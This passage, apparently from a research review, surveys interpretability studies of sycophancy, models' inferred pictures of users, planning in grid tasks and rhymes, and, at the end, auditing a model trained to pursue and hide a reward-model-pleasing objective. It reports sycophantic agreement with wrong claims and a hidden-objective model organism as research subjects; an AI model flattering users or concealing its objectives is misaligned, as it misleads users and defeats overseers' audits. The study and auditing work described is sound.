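Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, studied three behaviours: agreeing with a wrong claim, agreeing with a correct one, and praising the user. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each and compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had a similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers, but only 0.07 by layer 25. Praise stayed below 0.2 with both throughout. Steering towards agreement with wrong claims changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while the other two behaviours changed by at most about 1 point.

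This is good evidence that praise is separate. The split between the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret, because they differ only in whether the user's claim is true. The later layers might contain two mechanisms for agreeing, or one mechanism and a signal that the claim is false, like the one Pandey describes.

Sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions may share a mechanism in some models but not in others. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied conversations in which a model either gave in on a fact or dropped a neutral position to endorse the user's view. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering directions for the two had a similarity of 0.84, and a probe trained on facts detected sycophancy about opinions almost as well as a probe trained on opinions (AUROC 0.91 versus 0.93). In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity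 was −0.11, and the probe trained on facts did much worse on opinions than the one trained on opinions (0.61 versus 0.92). Each model wrote its own replies for the test, so some of the difference between the models may come from differences in those replies.

### Deferring to users and to textbooks

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that agreement with a user's false claim is a failure within in-context updating, the generally useful process by which a model revises its answer in response to new information. A model that never updated its answers this way would not be sycophantic, but it would also ignore a correct textbook. They gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied its source. The models followed experts, references and lookup tools far more often than the user,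 and the user more often than an unqualified third party. The results changed little when only a private grader, rather than the user, would see the answer, which counts against the idea that the models were mainly trying to please the user.

Models that resisted users' opinions also tended to resist sources described as trustworthy. Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When such a source took the same position, the rates were 27% and 98%.

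To test for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues looked for individual weights that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They scored each weight w by

score = −w · ∂ℓ/∂w,

averaged over sycophantic answers, where ℓ is the model's loss on the answer. This estimates how much less likely the answer would become if w were zero. They protected weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks and set 1,000 of the highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, out of billions. The table shows how far a claim moved the model's log-odds in the direction it supported, before and after this pruning:

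| Claim | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The user supports a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| The user doubts a correct answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 14.05 → 8.53 |
| A reliable source supports the correct answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

The pruned models were less sycophantic but also less willing to accept good corrections. In Llama, the influence of a correct claim from a reliable source fell by 53%, more than the 35% fall for the user's wrong claims. Performance on most unrelated tasks changed little, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. When Shapira and colleagues chose weights using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the selected weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched the original selection. Repeating the original search with new examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while a search based on recalling facts gave about 1%. Sycophancy and the acceptance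 of good corrections therefore share part of their mechanism, though probably not all of it.

Half of the examples used to choose the weights contained a suggested answer and half contained only doubt, so the experiment was not designed to separate opinion heads from pushback heads. Yet in Llama, pruning reduced the effect of suggestions by 35% and the effect of the user's doubt by only 11%, as one would expect if doubt depends on different components. In Qwen, both effects fell by about 40%, so suggestions and doubt may share more components there.

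### One role or several

Sycophancy covers a group of behaviours with similar results. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), experts consistently recognise unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagree about many other behaviours. Two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons and need different remedies (*Gotta Catch them all*, 2026).

Adopting an answer the user proposes and abandoning an answer the user doubts are two functional roles, because they have different causes and immediate effects, even when both lead to the same wrong answer. The separate heads in Llama and Mistral support this division, as does the difference between base models and assistants. Praise is a further role, and Shapira and colleagues' pruning had no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work or excessive validation of their personal judgements.

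The component that makes a model agree with a user's stated answer probably has a broader role than the word "sycophancy" suggests. Whether the model has given a claim too much weight depends on the evidence for that claim, and the same component could pass on both a user's mistake and an expert's correction. If so, its role is to pass on proposed answers, sometimes with too much influence, and no component is specifically for sycophancy.

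Researchers could test this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both teams used, by ablating the opinion heads and then showing the model a textbook passage that corrects one of its mistakes. If the model still accepted the correction, the heads would be more specific to users than the pruning results suggest.

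## The model's picture of its user

A model can adapt to users who have said nothing about themselves. If someone mentions Shibuya Crossing and then asks where to renew a driving licence, the model may suggest an office in Tokyo. In functional terms, hints in the conversation produce an estimate of who the user is and what they want, which then affects the reply. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, report directions in the residual stream that correspond to such estimates in several open-weight chatbots.

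An estimate can play this role even if it is wrong. Suppose a model mistakes a retired woman for a young man and recommends young men's clothes. The state that explains the recommendation represents a young man, so a probe trained on the label "retired woman" would target the wrong state. The labels have to come from the model's behaviour, because the user's true age and gender don't show what the model inferred.

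### Labels from the model's own behaviour

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), a study from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues infer the labels from the model's replies. They add a question whose answer depends on the attribute, and a second model judges what the reply assumed about the user. They call the result a revealed belief.

They tested this on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants reported their own demographics. To find out which gender Llama-3.1-8B assumed, they asked it to write the user's Wikipedia infobox and obituary. They kept only the conversations where both replies implied the same gender, whether or not it matched the participant's report. A decoder trained to read the model's activations matched the reported gender 61% of the time and the gender implied by the replies 73% of the time. It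 also predicted the implied gender better than a linear probe trained on the reported genders. The probe's training labels may not fully explain this gap, because the decoder also received more of the activations.

The added question can change the estimate it is meant to measure. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two requests without such a strong bias, and those worked only for gender and only in the 8B model.

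Asking the model directly is simpler but can also mislead. On PRISM, Llama-3.1-70B's direct answers matched users' reported gender 26% of the time in free text and 6% in multiple-choice form, while a decoder for the same model reached 47%. Models may avoid guessing a user's gender openly, even when their replies assume one.

### Belief self-distillation step by step

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, do ask the model directly, using multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes. These include gender, income, education, trust in AI and intent. In distillation, one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Here both are copies of the same model, and training leaves the weights of both unchanged. The method has four steps:

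1. The experimenters give the first copy a conversation and ask it about the user. They vary the wording, rotate the options so that no letter has an advantage, and average the probabilities. For income, the result b might be 0.7 for low, 0.2 for middle and 0.1 for high.
2. They take the first copy's residual stream h at one layer, at the last token of the conversation. A read map A compresses its 4,096 numbers to 128: v = Ah.
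3. They give the second copy the same question without the conversation. A write map B turns v back into a full-length vector, which they add to the second copy's residual stream at the same layer: h′ = h + Bv. In this formula, h belongs to the second copy.
4. They compare the second copy's answer probabilities, b̂, with b, and adjust A and B to bring the two closer.

The measure of distance in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

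D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ bᵢ log(bᵢ / b̂ᵢ),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the second copy gave 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three incomes, the divergence would be 0.7 log(0.7/0.3) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.34.

The second copy receives information about this user only through the 128 numbers. Training therefore has to encode in them whatever information the answers depend on, in a form the later layers can use after B adds it.

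The training data combined about 27,000 real chats with 31,000 adversarial prompts, because ordinary chats contain few hostile users. The labels are somewhat noisy. Across different wordings of the same question, an average of 72% to 78% of answers matched the majority answer, depending on the model.

### Reading and writing the user vector

To test reading, Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the model's most probable answer from v. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. A perfect score is 1, and chance here is about 0.34.

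To test writing, they took the difference between the average v for two values of an attribute, such as "male" and "female", and used B to add it to the model's activations. The flip rate is the share of answers that changed to the target value. For comparison, they also steered with a difference of means from the full residual stream and with a random vector, both the same size as the first edit.

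| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading from the 128 numbers (F1) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Reading from the full residual stream (F1) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Flip rate, user vector | 78% | 51% | 44% |
| Flip rate, ordinary steering | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Flip rate, random vector | 13% | 27% | 15% |

Compression loses little of the information a probe can extract, and steering with the user vector works better than the ordinary method in all three models. This advantage depends on the learned map B. With v unchanged, B did better than a random map of the same shape on 85 of 86 pairs of values in Llama, 62 in Qwen3 and 71 in OLMo-3.

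The comparison with ordinary steering is not quite even, because B had already been trained to change answers to this kind of multiple-choice question and the difference of means had not. That training probably explains some of the gap between 78% and 21%. The edits also changed free text in a few published examples, including the protagonist of a story and a film recommendation. The model's estimate of the user's intent influences whether it refuses a request.

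As with other steering results, the model may not depend on the same subspace in an ordinary conversation. Researchers could test this by ablating the subspace during such a conversation and checking whether the model's replies stop adapting to the user.

The edits were not very selective. In Llama, they flipped 78% of answers about the target attribute but also changed 37% of answers about the other twelve. This may mean the edits are imprecise, but a model that now represents the user as having a low income might also reasonably revise its estimate of the user's education. The 13 attributes also don't correspond to 13 separate representations, since the directions for four of them, including trust in AI and tolerance of its errors, were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

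Success varied by attribute and model. Edits to the user's trust in AI worked at least 86% of the time in every model, while edits to the user's continent worked 75% of the time in Llama, 32% in OLMo-3 and 18% in Qwen3.

The average user vector suggests whom a model assumes it is talking to by default. The three models arrange their user vectors in partly similar ways, and in all three, probes decoded the average as a European man with a middle income and benign intentions, though only the intentions with high confidence. Choi and colleagues found other defaults in Llama models, which tended to assume that the user lived in the United States and wrote stories about a woman. A model's "default user" therefore seems to depend on the question and on the conversations that researchers average over.

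### Stated attributes and natural hints

Many earlier studies told the model about the user or used obvious hints. To test whether such studies find the same state that arises in natural conversations, Holmov and colleagues put statements such as "I don't have much money" before everyday tasks and trained probes on the model's activations. They then tested these probes on natural conversations. They also did the reverse, training probes on natural conversations and testing them on the prompts with statements. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models.

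| Probe trained on | Tested on statements | Tested on natural conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.39 to 0.43 |
| Natural conversation | 0.58 to 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.72 |

A probe trained on statements is almost perfect on more statements but only slightly better than chance on natural conversation. The wording probably explains much of this gap. Each value had only four fixed phrasings, and the test prompts combined the same phrasings with new tasks. A probe could therefore score 0.99 by recognising four sentences per value, much as Garg's wording classifier matched the 2024 user-attribute probes. Natural conversations don't contain those sentences, and the evidence for a low income might instead be a question about cheap meals or several faint hints in different messages.

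The labels also differ, since the statements are labeled with what the user said and the natural conversations with the model's own answer. A probe that learned to predict the first kind of label perfectly could still be wrong about the second.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that artificial cues can produce representations unlike those that arise in natural conversation. That may be true, but probes trained on natural conversation scored well above chance on the statements, so the two kinds of representation have something in common. A fairer test would use many more phrasings and label both sets with the model's own answers.

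### A decoder that follows edits to neurons

Choi and colleagues' decoder is a copy of the model that they fine-tuned to answer questions about the original's activations. In a typical training example, the system prompt (background instructions that precede the conversation) mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. The decoder receives activations only from the user's question and has to answer questions about the user. The training data covered 74 attributes, and on most tests the decoder read attributes outside that set at least about as well as free-form direct questions did. Researchers can therefore ask about attributes they didn't choose in advance, which belief self-distillation doesn't allow.

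The decoder, like others that answer in words, might simply recover the text of the user's message and draw its own conclusion. Choi and colleagues have some evidence against this. In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified 14 neurons that strongly influenced whether the model treated a user as French, along with similar sets for India and South Korea. When they strengthened the French set while the model processed a user's message, the model became more likely to give France as the user's country, and the decoder's answer changed accordingly. The message stayed the same, so the decoder was not relying only on the original words.

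A decoder that read a single middle layer and one that read all layers were about equally good at reading the user's attributes. The researchers also used each decoder for steering, by adjusting the activations until the decoder gave a new answer such as "male". The model's replies reliably changed to match only with the all-layer decoder. With the single-layer decoder, the edits mostly changed the decoder's answer and not the model's replies.

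Belief self-distillation can steer from one layer because its training measures success by the model's own answers. Relying on one layer is still a limitation. Holmov and colleagues chose the layer where reading and ordinary steering worked best together, but if a model builds up its estimate over many layers, they would have captured only part of the process.

### Identity or topic

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied hints that never name a group. For each of 50 scenarios, GPT-4o wrote matching conversations, some with food, hobbies or slang associated with a group and one with neutral details. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations. Hints associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models (7 to 14 billion parameters), but hints associated with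 white users did not change any model's recommendations.

Yan and colleagues used activation patching at the last token to find the layers that mattered, then measured how much the hints changed the activations there:

size = ‖h_hints − h_neutral‖ / ‖h_request‖,

where h_request comes from the request for films without any conversation. Larger internal changes went with larger changes in the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. This is what one would expect if the model inferred the user's group and acted on it. It is also what one would expect if a conversation about Kwanzaa simply made films on related subjects more likely. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two.

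One of their results suggests that much of the internal change is specific to the conversation. When a conversation hinted at two attributes, such as race and gender, they could partly reconstruct the combined change from the changes that each kind of hint produced alone in the same scenario. The average fit was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. It fell to about 0.10 when they used the changes from another scenario with the same groups. If the main effect were a fixed direction for "this user is Black", the choice of scenario should have mattered much less.

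A smaller shared component may still affect the recommendations. In Mistral-7B, subtracting the average direction for gender lowered the share of gender-associated films by 17 percentage points and barely changed the share of race-associated films. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting the direction for race lowered the share of race-associated films by 13 points, but it also lowered the share of age-associated films by 10. The strongest edits subtracted five times the component. This reverses the component rather than removing it, so these edits are closer to steering than to ablation.

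Real conversations give more reason to doubt that models infer demographics well. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, added requests for advice to tens of thousands of them. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged about $360, while individual conversations could differ by $20,000. Topic was a better predictor. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salaries, and conversations about job hunting led to lower ones. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended to two users:

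| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Linear probes for demographics did poorly on these conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess seven attributes. It did better on only two of them, gender and English proficiency, than it would have by always guessing the most common value.

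The labels here are the users' own reports, so the low scores show that models often fail to work out who their users are, not that they have no picture of them. Kimi guessed "male", "18 to 34" and "native speaker" too often, and a model that treated most people as young male native speakers would still have a picture of them, though an inaccurate one. Topic may also have its effect through such a picture, if talk of luxury travel makes the model assume the user is rich. Researchers could test this by changing the topic while using the user vector to hold the model's estimate of income fixed.

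### Recognising a particular person

A model may also recognise its user as a specific individual. Transluce's *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, tested this by giving Claude models the email address, name and occupation or employer of 280 people. These were well-known figures in AI, invented employees of their organisations, other celebrities and ordinary Americans.

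Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said when the user was a well-known AI figure than when the user was an ordinary person. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5.0 points less confident. The invented employees produced smaller drops, so the employer accounts for only part of the effect. Askell's identity also lowered confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families, and the drop was significant in 16. In the main experiments on two Claude models, the models' written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials.

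None of the 13 attributes in belief self-distillation would capture a model's belief that its user is Amanda Askell. The mechanism may also be different, because a model given the user's name has to recall facts about that person, while a model estimating income has to combine hints. Zhong and colleagues studied only behaviour, not the mechanism. The internal studies used much smaller models, most with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which may recognise fewer people. The individuals who produce the largest shifts also vary between models. In GLM-5.2, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest overall shift and Askell ranked 45th, so researchers looking for the mechanism would have to choose test identities separately for each model.

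## Goals, maps and plans while a task is under way

A model's behaviour also depends on what the user has asked it to do. Suppose a prompt shows a small grid and tells the model to reach the square marked G. The role "pursues this goal" has several parts, and researchers can look for each one separately:

| Part of the role | On the grid | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Where G is | A probe can read G's position |
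| Present state | Where the model's own marker and the walls are | A probe can read these too |
| Steps between | Up, up, left | A probe can read several moves in advance |
| Effect on action | The next move | Editing one of the other parts changes the move |

A system can have some of these parts without the others. For example, a system that always moved closer to G would need to represent G and its own position but would not need a plan, and it would get stuck at the first wall that blocked the direct route. A goal like this lasts only as long as the task, unlike an objective acquired in training.

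### A language model on a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for all four parts in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each prompt showed a grid as text, with one token per cell, and the model had to choose whether to move up, down, left or right next. The grids ranged in size from 7×7 to 15×15 and in layout from open floors to mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest.

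In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key and reached G. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress.

To find out what the model represents, they saved activations from the last three tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning. They trained a probe to predict what a cell contained from these activations and the cell's coordinates. Repeating the prediction for every cell produces a map. A small neural network used as the probe was right about 70% of the time, and at most 75.7%, on 11×11 grids. It recognised 83% to 99% of goal cells, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too. Its best single guess was on average less than two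 steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. It was much less reliable at identifying walls.

A linear probe reached only 39.1% on the 11×11 grids. This doesn't establish that the model encodes the map non-linearly, though Arghal and colleagues take it as a sign that it does. The probe's score for each type of cell adds one term from the activations to one from the coordinates, so the probe can only divide the grid into a few blocks with straight edges. It couldn't mark scattered walls even if the activations represented every wall linearly. A separate linear probe for each cell, as in the work on Othello, would be a fairer test.

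### Mistakes that make sense on the decoded map

If the model moves left when G is above it, it may not be pursuing the goal, or it may represent G in the wrong place. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations by working out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one, ranging from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% on grids with few walls. They attribute a substantial share of the failures to a poor map rather than to a lack of goal-directedness.

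These figures are hard to judge without a baseline. When G lies diagonally across an open floor, two of the four moves are equally good, so many mistakes would count as good moves even on a map with G in a random place. Scoring the same moves on maps decoded from other grids would show how many.

The decoded map also predicted only 82.5% of the model's moves, compared with about 87% for the true grid. If the model acted on exactly this map, it should have predicted the moves better than the true grid did. Arghal and colleagues reply that choosing one square for G discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did, but allowing more candidates makes more moves count as correct anyway.

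### Before and after reasoning

After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to decode. A decoder trained on the model's later moves correctly predicted the next one 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards.

This decoder predicted ten moves at once, so it couldn't use one predicted move to help predict the next. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Activations from after the reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, but worse ones for five or more. However, routes often continue in a straight line, so a decoder that recovered only the general direction of G would easily beat random guessing.

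Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the grid's layout towards the immediate choice. A simpler reading is that the model has usually chosen a move by the end of its reasoning, so keeping the map at those tokens is less useful.

### Why only patching every layer worked

For the patching experiments, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. No move was best in both grids, and the model chose correctly in each. They patched activations from one grid into the other at layer 7, 15 or 23, either at the grid tokens or at the tokens the probes had read. None of the 456 single-layer patches changed the model's move.

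Patching all the layers at once did change the model's move, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the move. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the model kept that move in all 144 cases.

The likely reason is that the information takes several routes. If a patch changes G's position only at layer 15, attention heads in earlier layers have already copied the old position to later tokens, where the patch doesn't reach it. Patching every layer prevents this, because attention heads can no longer copy the old position from any layer.

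But patching the whole grid at every layer is almost the same as typing a different grid, and patching the last token at every layer copies in the finished answer. Either patch should change the move whether or not the model has a map. The experiments therefore don't prove that GPT-OSS-20B uses the decoded map, or the decoded plan, to choose where to go. A better test would patch a band of neighbouring layers, or edit only G's position on the decoded map and check whether the model heads for the new square.

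*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used directions found by linear probes to steer language models' beliefs during strategic games. The models' actions changed consistently but only slightly, which suggests that the beliefs influence the choice of action without dominating it.

### Networks that play games

Causal evidence of planning came earlier from networks trained to play games. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied the chess program Leela's network on tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. Patching the network's activations at the squares where those later moves would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of current move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven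 moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this behavior varies greatly between positions.

A network may find a move by looking ahead and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that preferences learned in training can override look-ahead in the same network.

The evidence is more complete for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find an agent's plans, tracked how they formed, and showed that editing them changed what the agent did. The agent's planning resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at the same time. These networks show that training can produce such mechanisms, but none was a language model, so they don't show whether chatbots have them.

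### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet. The line ended in "grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led to it.

As Jacopin (2026) explains in *Planning or Improvisation?*, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers using features that people can label. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline between two rhyming lines, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

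They also tried suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" at each token in turn, which had an effect only at the newline. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than the grid study offers, because the researchers edited the supposed plan at a single token and the predicted word appeared several words later. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

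Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found similar planning in Claude Opus 4.6 with a different method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. At the newline, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered Opus 4.6 along the difference between the two activations. This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The descriptions can include false details, so the steering result is better evidence of a plan than the description alone.

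### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require a plan to have two effects. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. A model might represent "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas", but that representation would have only the first effect, because the model would write "is" next whether or not it knew the answer.

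Their simplest test needs very little foresight. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" if the next word is going to be "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest reliably produced "an" where it was needed. The two smallest always produced "a".

Setting the features for words such as "accountant" to zero made the models that had succeeded worse at choosing "an". Strengthening those features fivefold where models had failed greatly improved their choices, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither edit had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because models choose "a" by default.

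To test whether the features raised the score of "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much smaller, so much of the influence must pass through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

### Disagreement over rhymes in open models

Qwen-3 seems to do less planning when it writes couplets. Near the end of the second line, certain features make it attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition.

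To test the second, they removed the last word from the original line and from the line written under steering, then had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often with both lines, so the words written under steering had not made that rhyme noticeably more likely.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They removed the whole first line and the final rhyme word, then asked the model to finish what remained. Every model produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance would predict. When the remaining text had been written under steering, the models produced the new rhyme sound at similar rates. For example, steering Gemma2 9B towards words ending in "-ight" changed the end of a line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a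 golden light".

In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still had access to the first line and was still being steered, so the new rhyme could have had causes other than the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed those other causes, so their test can more easily detect a small contribution from those words. Most likely, many models prepare slightly for a rhyme, but in Qwen-3 the preparation is too weak to matter much while the first line is still available.

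### Where the rhyme is stored

Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model they tested by steering at the last word of the first line. This doesn't by itself show planning, because it resembles changing the word that the next line has to rhyme with, and a model that improvised would follow that change too. Steering at the newline is more informative, since it leaves the original word in place.

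Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme at the newline much better than at the first word of the second line. They then patched the newline with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Jacopin did the same with small open models, replacing the newline's residual stream at every layer. Both results appear below beside those for Claude:

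| Model | Edit at the newline | Lines with the new ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Add a feature for another word | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Change "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description | About half |
| Gemma-3-27B | Patch the residual stream at layer 33 | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Patch the residual stream at any one layer | Near zero |
| Small open models | Patch the residual stream at every layer | 11 of 1,260, compared with 4 without the patch |

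In Gemma-3-27B, the position where patching has the most effect on the rhyme shifts around layer 30 from the last word of the first line to the newline. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that copy the rhyme from the word to the newline. Patching any one of these heads, or the top three together, had no measurable effect, but patching all five gave the new rhyme 46% of the time. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%.

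Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the newline in Gemma2 9B. In the other models, later tokens continue to get the rhyme from the last word itself. Those models could still plan if they use that word while choosing the words in between.

Jacopin also added features for rhyme words at the newline in small models. The injected word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. These features directly promote a word, so they may not be the kind a model would use to store a plan. The patching result is more general because patching replaced everything at the newline.

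In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline, yet replacing those activations changes almost nothing. The map decoded from GPT-OSS-20B in the grid study could likewise be readable but unused at the tokens where the probe found it.

### Different mechanisms for different tasks

The same model may plan in one task and improvise in another. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2B the couplet about the carrot. The model finished it with "a crunchy habit", but no feature met their criteria for planning, and the features that promoted "habit" mattered only just before the word appeared.

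The same model did plan in some programming tasks. When it had to sort pairs by their second element, a feature for the index "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote it. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket early, and the program failed its test. Nainani and colleagues excluded cases in which the future token appeared in the prompt, because the feature might have been responding to that earlier occurrence.

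The components that carry a plan can also differ between tasks. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carry much of the rhyme plan. In four examples, replacing these heads' normal outputs with their outputs under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect. The same heads contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question, where a head in a later layer seemed more important. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different mechanisms for writing couplets and for choosing "a" or "an". They suggest that models learn to plan one task at a time, starting with tasks that are common in training and easy to learn.

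### How many steps ahead

Rhymes don't cleanly measure how far a model can look ahead, because a model can often end a line on a suitable word without much preparation. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a puzzle in which several paths of equal length leave a starting point, and the model has to name the first step on the path to a given target. All the first steps look alike, so the model has to trace the path internally, and longer paths take more steps to trace.

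The models had to answer without written reasoning. A tiny transformer trained from scratch managed three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached seven with only examples in the prompt. A model counted as succeeding if it did reliably better than chance, even by a small margin, so these figures are upper limits rather than distances at which the models were dependable.

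Models trained on five-step problems could sometimes solve problems with up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues conclude that discovering the method is harder than carrying it out. When they trained models to write the path backwards from the target, the models solved twenty-step problems after 20 training updates.

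## Objectives instilled by training

Some tendencies that a model acquires in training persist across prompts, unlike a goal set in a prompt, and some of these may be objectives. A style can persist too, but an objective makes behaviour depend on beliefs about what would achieve it, and researchers can test for that dependence. Suppose a model puts chocolate in every recipe it writes. If it does so because it believes a scoring system rewards chocolate, it should switch to vanilla once it believes the system rewards vanilla instead. If the chocolate is only a style, the model should keep adding it whatever it learns about anyone's tastes.

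### A model with 52 false beliefs

Nobody knows exactly which objectives training has given an ordinary model, so it is hard to check whether a method for finding them works. Researchers therefore train a model to have a chosen objective, then ask auditors who don't know the objective to identify it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can score each method.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues reported a test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's objective was to please reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide these biases. One belief was that reward models rate recipes higher if they include chocolate, even when it is unsuitable.

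*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. Interpretability was one of several techniques they used. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes how teams used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active.

The training data was another source of evidence. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes AI agents that played the same game, and both interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning it. A single agent succeeded in only 13% of attempts, and a common weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic also used the game while developing the agents, so these rates may be too high.

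A training document about chocolate shows what the model was supposed to learn, and an active feature gives some evidence of what the model represents. Neither identifies the components through which the belief affects the recipes the model writes.

### Auditing 56 models

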